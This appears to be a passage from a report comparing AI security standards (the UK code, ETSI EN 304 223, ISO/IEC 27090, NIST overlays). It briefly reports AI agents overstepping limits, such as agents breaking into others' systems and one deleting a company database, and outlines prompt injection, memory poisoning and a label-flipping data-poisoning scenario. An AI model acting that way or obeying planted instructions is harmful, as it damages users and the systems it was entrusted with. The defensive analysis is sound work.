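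Comparable records of these incidents are also lacking. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the continuing exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and others. Near-misses belong mainly to the exchange, because nobody has yet been harmed and often no law requires a report. Eurasia Review proposes a common format that would record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Aviation has benefited from this kind of reporting for decades, but unlike a pilot, a laboratory may have to reveal trade secrets, such as how it trains and tests an unreleased model, to describe a near-miss in useful detail.

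## The UK code and ETSI's baseline requirements

A company that wants its suppliers to follow the advice in the earlier sections needs numbered requirements it can cite in a contract. The UK government drafted a list of such requirements for AI security, and ETSI turned it into a European standard within a year.

### From a British code to a European standard

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It planned to issue a voluntary code in the UK and then use it to create a global standard. According to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, 80% of respondents supported this plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the draft's 12 principles. The final code has 13 principles, so these figures do not measure support for the whole text. Respondents also asked for more detail on how to apply the code.

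The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. The code builds on the 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and its partners, and was accompanied by an implementation guide that respondents had requested. According to the government's web page for the two documents, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads a list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. The government intended to submit both documents to ETSI and later revise them to match whatever ETSI adopted.

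ETSI published technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) observed that the specification looked indistinguishable from the UK code, although ETSI had not mentioned the UK's role. An ETSI spokesperson then confirmed that DSIT and the NCSC "wrote the precursor guidance".

The two texts are almost identical, and most of the changes only made the code usable outside Britain. "UK consumers" became "consumers", for example, and ETSI dropped a table that matched typical British organisations to their roles. ETSI (2025) also added notes on how its roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

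ETSI's specification listed 21 outside documents as "normative references", meaning that readers need them to apply the text. They included ISO/IEC 27001, a well-known standard for managing information security, but also corporate publications from Google, Cisco and Amazon and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company would have found it hard to show that it had applied all of these. When ETSI turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, it made the same documents informative, so a company can meet the standard without applying them.

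An ETSI technical committee can approve a specification itself, but for a European standard ETSI also has to consult the national standards bodies, which collect comments in their countries and then cast weighted votes. Slovenia's body took comments on ETSI's draft until 30 November 2025, eight days before the voting period ended, and published the standard on 6 January 2026. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

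The vote gives the text wider backing and a single status across Europe, so a supplier doesn't face one baseline in Slovenia and another in Estonia. It adds little evidence that the measures work, because the national bodies vote on the document without testing its requirements on real systems. The provisions barely changed during the process.

The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held a consultation session with industry in November 2025. It expects organisations to cite the standard in procurement and use it to prepare evidence for audits. In January 2026, the public-sector news site Wired-Gov reported that the UK would soon update its own code to match EN 304 223.

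### Scope and roles

The standard covers any engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, forecasts or decisions, for objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters as well as chatbots. ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test AI systems only for research and will never deploy them.

This exclusion depends on whether anyone will deploy the system, not on how dangerous the research is. A university team that gives an experimental agent access to the internet could fall outside the standard, even though the agent might break into other people's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A commercial laboratory that tests a model before releasing it is not exempt.

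ETSI divides everyone concerned into five groups:

- *Developers* create or adapt an AI model or system.
- *System operators* deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, maintain it, or do either for a client.
- *Data custodians* control who may use the data and protect its integrity.
- *End-users* are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- *Affected entities* are other people and technologies, including some that never interact with the system.

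An organisation can belong to several groups. ETSI describes affected entities as "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means they are affected indirectly.

Developers, system operators and data custodians have nearly all the duties. End-users have one, to protect sensitive data such as training data from unauthorised access. This duty makes sense for an employee but hardly for a shopper, who has no access to training data and has not agreed to follow the standard.

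### The 13 principles

ETSI arranges the 13 principles in five phases and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principle | An example of a "shall" | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Tailor security training to each person's role | 4 of 5 |
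| Secure design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Assess outside components for risks specific to AI | 8 of 9 |
| Secure design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Tell operators about threats the developer cannot resolve | 5 of 7 |
| Secure design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Support human oversight with technical measures wherever it serves to control a risk | 1 of 5 |
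| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | 6 of 7 |
| Secure development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities | 5 of 6 |
| Secure development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Justify in writing the use of a poorly documented model | 6 of 6 |
| Secure development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Keep an audit trail of the system's design | 3 of 6 |
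| Secure development | 9. Test and evaluate | Test the system before deploying it | 2 of 6 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Explain how the system will use people's data | 4 of 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches | Provide security updates where possible | 2 of 4 |
| Secure maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Log the actions of the system and its users | 1 of 4 |
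| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Securely delete data when retiring a system | 2 of 2 |

The phases add the end of a system's life to those in the 2023 guidelines. A company that transfers a model or its training data to a new owner must involve its data custodians, because security problems can pass from one system to the next.

Mandatory requirements are least common in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring. Only 4 of their 15 provisions contain a "shall", compared with 45 of the 57 provisions under the other principles. For example, operators have to log what the system does, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. A company could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still miss an attack recorded in its own logs.

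### "Shall" and "should"

The British code uses "shall" and "should" as ETSI does. According to *The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, "shall" in the code is binding on anyone who chooses to comply. Under ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion to the standard, organisations are expected to follow a "should" recommendation unless it is inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model.

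Developers "shall" release hashes of model components but only "should" log changes to system prompts. This difference is hard to justify by risk. Rewriting a system prompt can do as much harm as altering the model file, but a hash reveals only changes to the file.

Keeping a log of prompt changes may be compulsory. Under provision 5.1.2-3, developers "shall" create an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of prompts, which would seem to have to include changes to them. The companion guide suggests putting system prompts under version control to meet this requirement. An assessor who read only provision 5.2.4-3 would accept a developer without a log, but one who also read 5.1.2-3 might not.

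ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. However, it requires them to test every model and system they release, and it requires both developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. The tests are therefore mandatory if an update counts as a new release, but ETSI only recommends counting it as one.

### The companion guide

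ETSI published the companion guide in May 2025 as a technical report, TR 104 128. It is based on the British implementation guide, and for each provision it describes the threat and suggests measures. The suggestions cover four kinds of system: a chatbot built on another company's LLM, a fraud detector, a large model that its developer sells access to, and an open-access model from a small organisation.

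Many of the examples allow for an organisation's size. A large company might adopt a formal framework for managing AI risk, while a small team might describe on a wiki page how it assesses risks. Organisations can meet the provisions in ways the examples don't describe. The examples can therefore guide a company, but a customer cannot reject a supplier merely for doing something else.

### A retailer's customer-service assistant

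Suppose an online retailer buys a language model, trains it further on past customer conversations and uses it to answer questions about orders and returns. The retailer is a developer because it adapts the model, a system operator because it deploys it, and a data custodian because it decides who may use its customer records. Its customers and service staff are end-users.

The retailer would probably be a developer even if it never trained the model. ETSI's definition of a developer includes adapting a system, which could mean writing a system prompt and connecting the model to an order database. One scenario in the companion guide describes a small shop as "developing and using" a chatbot that relies on an outside provider's LLM. The retailer would be a system operator if it bought a finished assistant and only installed it.

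The main provisions that bind the retailer are these:

1. Before buying the model, it documents the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. It assesses the model for risks specific to AI and investigates the supplier.
2. It trains the model in a separate environment. The customer conversations are not public, so they have to stay in the training and development environments.
3. Before launch, it re-runs evaluations on the model and tests the whole assistant. It also prepares and tests plans for incidents and recovery.
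4. At launch, it tells customers how it will use and store their data, including whether employees read the conversations. It also explains the assistant's limits.
5. While the assistant is in service, the retailer logs its actions, delivers security updates and warns customers before changing the model.
6. When it retires the assistant, it securely deletes the relevant data and configuration details.

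In practice, other developer duties fall to the supplier. The retailer does not give the model to anyone else, so it has no hashes to release. It also cannot document which public websites the original training data came from unless the supplier tells it.

This last point shows a weakness in the standard. ETSI only recommends that developers make their documentation available to operators, but an operator that uses a poorly documented model has to justify the decision in writing, share that justification with end-users and add safeguards. A supplier can withhold the information without breaking a requirement, and the retailer then has to explain the gap to its customers. The retailer can avoid this by making the documentation a condition of the purchase, though a small shop may not have the bargaining power to insist on it.

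A few requirements are awkward when read literally. The retailer has to require "all staff", including warehouse packers, to keep up with the latest AI security threats. It also has to tell customers about model updates in advance, but if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may change it without warning. The contract would also need to require the supplier to give notice of changes.

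### The same assistant with the power to issue refunds

The retailer now connects the assistant to its payment system so that it can refund customers. This makes the assistant an AI agent, but the retailer's roles stay the same and ETSI's text contains no separate provisions for agents. The most relevant provision, 5.1.2-6, requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions "required for functionality" on other systems and to assess the risks of those permissions.

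| What a refund agent needs | Nearest provisions | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | 5.1.2-6: grant only what the system's functions require ("shall") | Whether permissions have to narrow for each task |
| Its own identity | 5.2.2-1: evaluate access controls and identify appropriate measures ("shall") | Whether the agent may use an employee's account |
| Reliable memory | 5.2.1-4: protect sensitive data from unauthorised access ("shall") | How to prevent the agent from saving false information |
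| Limits on delegation | 5.1.2-6, and 5.1.2-7: investigate outside providers ("shall") | How much authority the agent may pass to another agent |
| Human approval | 5.1.4-1: build in the capability for human oversight ("should") | Which refunds a person has to approve |
| Traceable actions | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions ("shall") | Whether the log has to show for whom the agent acted |

Provision 5.1.2-6 would stop the retailer from letting the agent change suppliers' bank details, because issuing refunds does not require that. It might still allow the agent to hold a permanent permission to refund any order. Refunds are one of the system's functions, so the permission is "required for functionality" even while the agent is only answering a question about delivery times. The rule described earlier is stricter because it makes an agent's authority also depend on the user and the current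 task.

The requirements leave a different kind of gap around an agent's memory. A customer might falsely write that a manager has approved refunds on all their future orders. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may act on it weeks later. This involves no unauthorised access to the data, because the agent made the entry itself. ETSI also requires organisations to check and clean data and inputs, but that provision applies "when designing the model" and when revising it, and the false entry is made during normal use.

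The standard only recommends building in the capability for human oversight, but a company that relies on oversight to control a risk must design, verify and maintain technical measures to support it. A retailer that has staff approve large refunds therefore takes on a duty that a retailer without reviewers avoids. The second retailer still has to manage the risk, perhaps with a low limit on each refund, but the standard gives it no particular reason to add a reviewer.

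The companion guide goes further than the standard on most of these points. In it, ETSI explains that provision 5.1.2-6 matters for "agentic systems" because attackers can coerce these systems and their actions are not fully predictable. ETSI advises organisations to consider what would happen if a system used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. They could also list every connection and permission and ask a security specialist what harm the system could do with them.

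The guide also distinguishes between letting a person cancel a chatbot's action afterwards and requiring a person to approve it first. Cancellation is enough when the chatbot books appointments or orders office supplies, because a mistake does limited harm. When it offers customers personalised packages, the legal and reputational risks are greater, so a person approves each offer first. By the same reasoning, the retailer would hold only large refunds for approval. The guide suggests measuring how accurately reviewers make such decisions.

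All this is advice, so a retailer could ignore it and still meet the standard. An assessor objecting to the false memory entry would have to use provision 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. That provision is broad enough to cover almost any problem with an agent, including accidental mistakes, but it doesn't help the retailer decide what to build. The Five Eyes guide to agents is much more specific about identity and delegation.

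ETSI likewise names prompt injection in the introduction as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but no provision mentions it. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples, which matter less to a refund agent than prompt injection does. A sensible retailer would add prompt injection to its own list of threats.

According to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, ETSI plans a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its announced topics include deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. None of these would settle how the refund agent should identify itself or delegate work. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (May 2026) is a technical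 specification concerning the platforms on which AI runs.

### Whether requirements this general can be tested

When ETSI (2025) announced the specification, it described the 72 provisions as "trackable", which is a weaker claim than calling them testable. A company can record what it has done about each provision, but another company that checked the same evidence might disagree about whether it was enough.

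Some provisions are easy to check. An assessor can look for a published vulnerability policy, or compute a model file's hash and compare it with the developer's. An assessor can also test permissions fairly objectively by listing everything the refund agent can do in the payment system, then removing the permissions one at a time in a test environment. A permission is unnecessary if the agent can still perform all its functions without it.

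Assessments and plans are harder to judge. Confirming that the retailer has a risk assessment takes a minute, but judging its quality takes much longer. ETSI also lets operators choose safeguards based on their own risk tolerance and the cost. Two retailers with identical agents could set refund limits of £20 and £2,000 and both meet the standard, provided they documented their reasons.

The requirement to withstand attacks is the hardest to test because ETSI sets no pass mark. It does not say how much resistance is enough, how many attempts an assessor should make or how skilled the attackers should be. ETSI cannot have meant that no attack may ever succeed, because it acknowledges in provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the safeguards. Agents based on current language models would probably all fail that standard, since attackers defeated every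 model in the large competition described earlier.

The companion guide explicitly excludes how to verify conformity, so it does not fill this gap. It gives some example figures, such as fixing critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days. Elsewhere it recommends "a rate limit of X requests per minute per user" and leaves the reader to choose X.

ETSI has assigned conformance assessment to another document, TS 104 216. EN 304 223 already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. But in January 2026, a month after EN 304 223 was adopted, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development. Without an agreed method, two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system, and a supplier can choose the more lenient assessor.

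There are good reasons to keep a baseline general. The same 72 provisions have to suit fraud detectors, chatbots and systems that companies have not built yet. If ETSI had required a particular filter against prompt injection, the requirement could have become useless once attackers learned to defeat the filter, as they did with twelve published defences. Auditors also have long experience with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets organisations set their own criteria for accepting risk. Their certificates help buyers by showing that a company manages security systematically, but they do not guarantee that attackers can't break in.

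A claim to meet EN 304 223 should be read in a similar way. For a buyer, the standard's own warning about remaining risk is a better guide than the stronger assurance that Scott Cadzow, chair of the ETSI committee responsible, gave when he announced the standard. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* quotes him as saying that "organisations can have full confidence in AI systems" that are secure by design.

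Buyers can make the general provisions testable by adding specific numbers to their contracts. For a refund agent, the buyer could specify the largest refund it may pay without approval, the number of prompt injection attempts in the acceptance test, and the attack success rate at which the agent fails that test. The contract should also let testers adapt their attacks to the agent.

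## ISO's threat guidance and NIST's control overlays

A security standard can be organised by threat, explaining what attacks such as data poisoning do and how to counter them, or by control, explaining how to apply safeguards such as limiting who can use a system. ETSI's EN 304 223, which Help Net Security describes as a set of baseline requirements, is closer to a list of controls. ISO/IEC 27090, a new standard on AI security, is organised by threat, while NIST is adapting its existing catalogue of controls.

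### Inside ISO/IEC 27090

A working group of SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information security, began developing the standard in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a commentary by the consultancy IsecT. ISO (2026) published the standard on 14 October 2026 for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems.

The standard's three main clauses cover the application of ordinary information security to AI (clause 5), the ways an attacker can compromise an AI system (clause 6), and mitigations (clause 7). Annex A maps attacks to the stages of a system's life and to its assets, so someone responsible for training data can look up the attacks on it. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

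Clause 7 also discusses how mitigations interact with threats and with one another, which matters because a measure against one attack can make another easier. For example, *Development-time threats*, part of the OWASP AI Exchange, an open online collection of AI security advice, notes that federated learning lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk of some of it leaking. Federated learning also makes poisoning harder to find, because nobody can inspect the whole data set.

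The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection. It also covers output injection, in which a model's answer contains something, such as a fragment of code, that harms the software receiving it. Each threat gets about a page on what it is, its possible consequences and how to detect and mitigate it. That is enough to introduce prompt injection but leaves little room to explain how to design an agent that can withstand it. The standard refers readers to research and other standards for more detail.

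ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring design flaws, bugs, accidents and insiders. The complaint about insiders matters less than the others, because an employee who poisons a data set uses much the same method as an outsider. ISO27001security also questions the emphasis on detecting attacks, since a passive control such as encryption works even if nobody notices the attack.

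The final wording fits this narrow focus. The draft of ISO (2025) covered "security threats and failures", but the published standard covers "security threats and compromises". Unlike a failure, which can be accidental, a compromise is usually deliberate.

### Guidance and certificates

ISO/IEC 27090 describes threats and ways to counter them but sets no requirements. Auditors certify an organisation by checking that it meets a standard's requirements, so no organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 27090. If a supplier claims this certification, a buyer should ask which standard the auditor used.

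It may have been ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, or ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI. Both require an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess and address risks, and review the results. Auditors issue certificates for both.

ISO/IEC 27090 can still affect such a certificate indirectly. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company must identify its risks, choose controls and record the reasons for its choices. If the company adds data poisoning to its list of risks because of the new guidance, the auditor can check whether it implemented the controls it chose.

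ISO/IEC 42001 contains little engineering detail, so it does not fill the same role. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* points out that the standard does not discuss how to train models, trace the origin of data or track model versions. The same page and the Five Eyes agencies both recommend making an organisation's existing security programme responsible for threats to AI.

ISO/IEC 27091 is the companion project on privacy. Privacy and security overlap in attacks such as membership inference, but a privacy violation doesn't always involve an attack. A guide to attacks is of little help, for example, when a hospital trains a model on records it had no right to use.

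### Agents in a text begun in 2022

When the working group started, few organisations used language models, and hardly any let a model act through tools. ISO27001security remarks that the spread of chatbots in 2023 changed the perspective on the subject. The group took account of this, since the published text covers prompt injection, a term that came into use only in September 2022.

Much of the guidance should therefore apply to agents. An agent's model can be poisoned or stolen like any other, and prompt injection is a greater danger to an agent than to a chatbot. The OWASP AI Exchange treats agent backdoors and biased fine-tuning as existing forms of poisoning, which suggests that agents do not need an entirely new list of attacks.

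The more serious gap is that a list of attacks has no natural place for problems that are not attacks, such as excessive permissions. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database and the assistant that removed a gym customer from a waiting list had no attacker behind them, so these incidents fall outside the standard's main subject. None of the main clauses or annexes has agents in its title, although federated learning has its own annex. According to ISO27001security, the scope also excludes the use of AI systems to attack other AI systems. A strict reading could leave out one compromised agent deceiving another.

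ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publishing it. If it waits that long, a full treatment of agents may not appear before the 2030s.

### The SP 800-53 catalogue

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any kind of information system. It groups them into families. AC-06, for example, is the sixth control in the access control family and requires least privilege. Many controls have optional additions called enhancements, numbered in brackets. SI-10(05), for instance, restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. Some controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

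Federal agencies must use the catalogue. They rate each system's potential impact as low, moderate or high, then start with the *baseline*, or standard set of controls, for that level. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that contractors must also apply the catalogue under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services. Other companies may use it voluntarily.

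An *overlay* adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. It can add, remove or reword controls, fill in details the catalogue leaves blank, and explain how to apply the controls. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists existing overlays for industrial equipment, national security systems and high-performance computing.

NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely the same as those for other software. Many organisations already apply these controls, and assessors have a companion guide, SP 800-53A, for checking them. An AI overlay would therefore build on work that agency staff have largely done and know how to inspect.

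NIST does not require anyone to use the AI overlays. A federal agency must still apply least privilege to an AI system if the system's baseline includes that control, as the moderate baseline does, but the agency can ignore the overlay's advice on how to apply it.

NIST writes the overlays by matching the attacks in its catalogue (by Vassilev and colleagues) with controls, identifying which of those controls the organisation should already have, and tailoring the selection to the use case. NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline, which is reasonable for many federal systems but not for a small company with a chatbot. At the workshop, NIST asked whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI and what it could use instead.

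### Least privilege for a model and for an agent

In the catalogue, AC-06 requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. NIST (2026) adapted this control to predictive models in an annotated outline for the first overlay. NIST has published no equivalent for agents, so the last column of the table only shows what such a version could contain, based on the rules for delegation described earlier.

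| Question | AC-06 in the catalogue | NIST's outline for predictive models | A possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access does it limit? | Users and programs acting for them | Users, services, models and the pipelines that train them | Also each agent, its tools and any agents it delegates to |
| What identity do they need? | Left to other controls | Consider separate, unshared identities for training pipelines, the services that run models, and monitoring agents | A separate identity for each agent, with a record of the user it is acting for |
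| How much access do they get? | What their assigned tasks require | Service accounts reach only specific data sets, model files and computers | Only what the user, the agent's grant and the current task all permit |
| When does access change? | When assigned tasks change | As the model moves through its life cycle | With each task, and sometimes during one |

Permissions are fairly simple to set for a model that predicts when machines will fail. The training pipeline can read past sensor data and write a new model file, while the service that runs the model can read that file but not change it. Staff can set these permissions in advance because each program has a fixed job.

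For an agent, "assigned tasks" is as ambiguous as ETSI's "required for functionality", because it could mean the agent's general job or only the current request. An overlay could remove the ambiguity by rewording the control, but NIST has not changed the wording of a requirement in any of the 11 controls it has worked out so far. It has only revised the controls' explanatory discussion and, in one case, filled in a blank.

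For the blank on vulnerability scanning, the outline suggests scanning when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. An assessor can check whether an organization follows this schedule more easily than whether it has heeded a general reminder that AI components differ from ordinary software.

An overlay for agents could also achieve much with controls already in the catalogue. Enhancement AC-06(10) requires an organisation to prevent ordinary users from carrying out privileged functions. The insider who asked a patching agent to "clean up the firewall logs" was an ordinary user, but the agent had the privileges to do it. An assessor might conclude that the company met the control because the insider's own account could not delete anything. An overlay could state that a request made through an agent counts as the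 user's own action.

Familiar controls can also be unsuitable for some AI systems. For SI-03(08), which concerns unauthorised commands, the outline recommends checking input for system commands, much as software detects SQL injection. This is sensible for sensor readings, but one of the outline's two examples is a system that screens job applicants' CVs. The NCSC's David C used a CV with a hidden instruction to explain why prompt injection differs from SQL injection. If the screening system uses a language model, a search for system commands will miss an instruction written in ordinary English. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, so the overlay for generative AI could correct this once it exists.

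### Five use cases and one outline

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the project in August 2025. It proposed five use cases, which NIST later assigned to four volumes. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the systems each use case covers.

| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume | Published by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Models that forecast or classify, for example in hiring or lending | IR 8605A | Annotated outline |
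| Adapting and using generative AI | Assistants and language models that create text, images or other content | IR 8605B | Nothing beyond the concept paper |
| Controls for AI developers | Practices for securing a model while building it | IR 8605C | Nothing beyond the concept paper |
| Using a single agent | A system that plans and acts with limited human supervision | IR 8605D | Nothing beyond the concept paper |
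| Using several agents | Agents that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal | IR 8605D | Nothing beyond the concept paper |

NIST released the outline on 8 January 2026 and took early comments until 13 February. The outline has worked entries for 11 controls and names 48 others that NIST might add, including penetration testing, data provenance and output filtering. At the January workshop, NIST asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay would become overwhelming.

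The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for the introductory and predictive volumes to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026 to announce that the project's name had changed from COSAiS to COSIS, but the page lists no draft after the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

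The volume on agents comes last in the planned order. Predictive models are a sensible place to test the method because they are common in industry and security staff understand them better. But an agency already deploying agents will have to work out its own version of the controls until then.

### The Cyber AI Profile and the work on agents

NIST is also writing a guide that starts from outcomes instead of threats or controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An outcome might be that an organisation keeps an inventory of its software, and the organisation can choose controls from SP 800-53 or elsewhere to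 achieve it.

The profile's tables set out what each outcome means for each of the three focus areas. They also give each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. The priorities partly answer the complaint that security guidance seldom shows what to do first. Security managers had told NIST that they already had a full workload and would benefit from priorities.

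The latest text appears to be a preliminary draft from December 2025, numbered IR 8596. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned an initial public draft for later that year. Early commenters asked for more on systems with several agents and on the risks of tool use, so the draft had some of the same gaps as ISO/IEC 27090.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, a month after CAISI's request for public comment on agent security. CAISI became CAISSI when the government adopted the term "Super Intelligence".

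NIST's work on agents that year produced a summary of the responses, ten principles for agent identity, and the October incident practices, which it developed with the NSA and CISA. All three are useful to agent designers, but none is a standard with requirements an assessor could check. The identity principles come closest, because NIST plans to follow them with a practice guide.

### One poisoned data set, two kinds of instruction

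Suppose a factory uses a model to predict which machine parts will fail. Every month it fine-tunes the model on 20,000 maintenance records, each with sensor readings and a label showing whether the part was faulty. A repair contractor who wants to hide poor work on one type of bearing changes 200 of the labels (1%) from "faulty" to "sound". After the next fine-tuning, the model stops warning about those bearings.

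An engineer could use Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 to find the attacks on training data, then read the entry on poisoning, which would explain what an attacker can do, the possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate the attack. The OWASP AI Exchange offers similar advice for free, and its *AI Security Overview* reports that the project contributed 70 pages to the ISO standard. The Exchange's measures include protecting the development environment, keeping sensitive data in a separate area with extra protection, and controlling where data and models come from.

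With NIST's outline, the engineer would work through a list of controls. Several of them bear on the contractor's attack:

| The engineer's question | Threat-based guidance | NIST's outline |
|---|---|---|
| What could be wrong with the data? | Describes poisoning and its consequences | Refers to numbered attacks in NIST's catalogue |
| Who may change the records? | Recommends protecting and separating the data | AC-06: restrict each account to specific data sets |
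| How would staff notice? | Explains how to detect this particular attack | SI-04(02): monitor all activity involving the data sets, and send alerts |
| Which version can they return to? | May recommend keeping earlier versions | CM-02: include data and pipeline settings in the recorded configuration |
| When may the new model go into service? | Leaves the decision to the organisation | SA-15(01): only when it meets the organisation's quality measures |
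| How would an assessor check the work? | Contains no requirements to check | Use NIST's existing assessment guide |

NIST's list is easier to turn into tasks for specific people. An administrator can stop the contractor's account from editing old records, and the monitoring team can set an alert for 200 changes in one evening. Months later, an assessor can confirm that both measures are still in place.

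The factory could apply the quality control and still put the poisoned model into service. Suppose it tests the model on 5,000 clean records, of which 50 describe faulty bearings of the affected type. The model misses all 50 but classifies 98% of the other 4,950 correctly. Its overall accuracy is 4,851 ÷ 5,000, or about 97%, which would pass a 95% threshold. An engineer who understands that an attacker may want to cause one specific error would measure the results separately for each type of part. Threat-based guidance teaches this better because it starts with what the attacker wants.

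Controls are more useful than threat guidance when there is no attacker. If a technician misunderstands a form and mislabels the same 200 records, an engineer has little reason to open a guide to deliberate attacks. Separate tests for each part would still reveal the error, and the recorded configuration would still let staff restore the earlier data. The access restriction would not help, because the technician was authorized to enter the labels.

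An engineer would do best to use the threat guide when deciding what to test and the controls when assigning the work. NIST's outline supports this by listing related attacks by number under each control. The outline is less clear about who is responsible for what when the factory buys its model from a supplier. The OWASP AI Exchange is more specific. Under its guidance, an organisation that adapts a model itself is responsible for the fine-tuning data, the tests and the decision to release the result, but it shares these responsibilities if it fine-tunes a model on a supplier's servers.

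### Slow consensus and unfinished drafts

ISO and IEC took about four years to produce ISO/IEC 27090. In that time, national delegates from many countries negotiated and approved the text. It will not change without notice, so a buyer in Brazil and a supplier in Japan can both refer to the 2026 edition in a contract and know that they mean the same document. They have to buy the standard, though, whereas NIST's publications are free.

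Engineers can use a draft long before it is final. The factory could have adopted NIST's advice on training pipelines in January 2026, nine months before the ISO standard came out, and sent NIST its objections. Drafting in public also lets NIST correct a poor assumption, such as its reliance on the moderate baseline, before it publishes the final version.

So far, though, NIST has been quick mainly at publishing plans. Fourteen months after the concept paper, its project page listed no full draft of any overlay. If NIST finishes the series in 2027, it will have taken about two years, half as long as ISO and IEC took. Starting from an existing catalogue should make this easier, but NIST then has to keep the catalogue stable while the risks of AI change quickly, a difficulty it raised at its workshop.

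International consensus has a further advantage for countries that do not want to depend on an American institute. The US Commerce Secretary has instructed CAISI to "ensure dominance of U.S. AI standards". This doesn't make NIST's technical advice worse, but it gives other governments a reason to prefer a text their own delegates could vote on.

The OWASP AI Exchange offers a third approach. Its contributors update it continuously, and anyone may copy it without permission. It describes itself as representing the consensus on AI security, but national bodies don't vote on it. It contributed 70 pages each to ISO/IEC 27090 and a draft European standard. Any agreement between the two standards may partly reflect this common source, so readers can't take it as independent confirmation.

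In April 2026, NIST, OWASP, the SANS Institute and other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their advice. The announcement, published by GlobeNewswire as *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), attributes real incidents to conflicting guidance. Its evidence is a SANS survey in which 27% of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills. That figure concerns training and does not show that conflicting guidance caused any breach. The announcement does not name ISO or ETSI among the founders.

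MOSAIC's more practical contribution may be a shared taxonomy from the OWASP AI Exchange that links terms and controls across standards. It could let the factory's engineer find the controls that match a description of poisoning without reading every document. The taxonomy will be less useful for agents until NIST writes controls for them.

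## When a standard carries legal force

EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 and NIST's overlays are voluntary for private companies. A company can still become bound by one of them through a contract, a customer's purchasing rules, a court's view of reasonable care, or a law that refers to it.

### Contracts, tenders and courts

If a supplier promises a bank that its fraud detector meets EN 304 223 and the product falls short, the bank can usually claim for breach of contract without showing that the supplier was careless. It still has to prove the shortfall, which is difficult when a provision is general, as many of ETSI's are.

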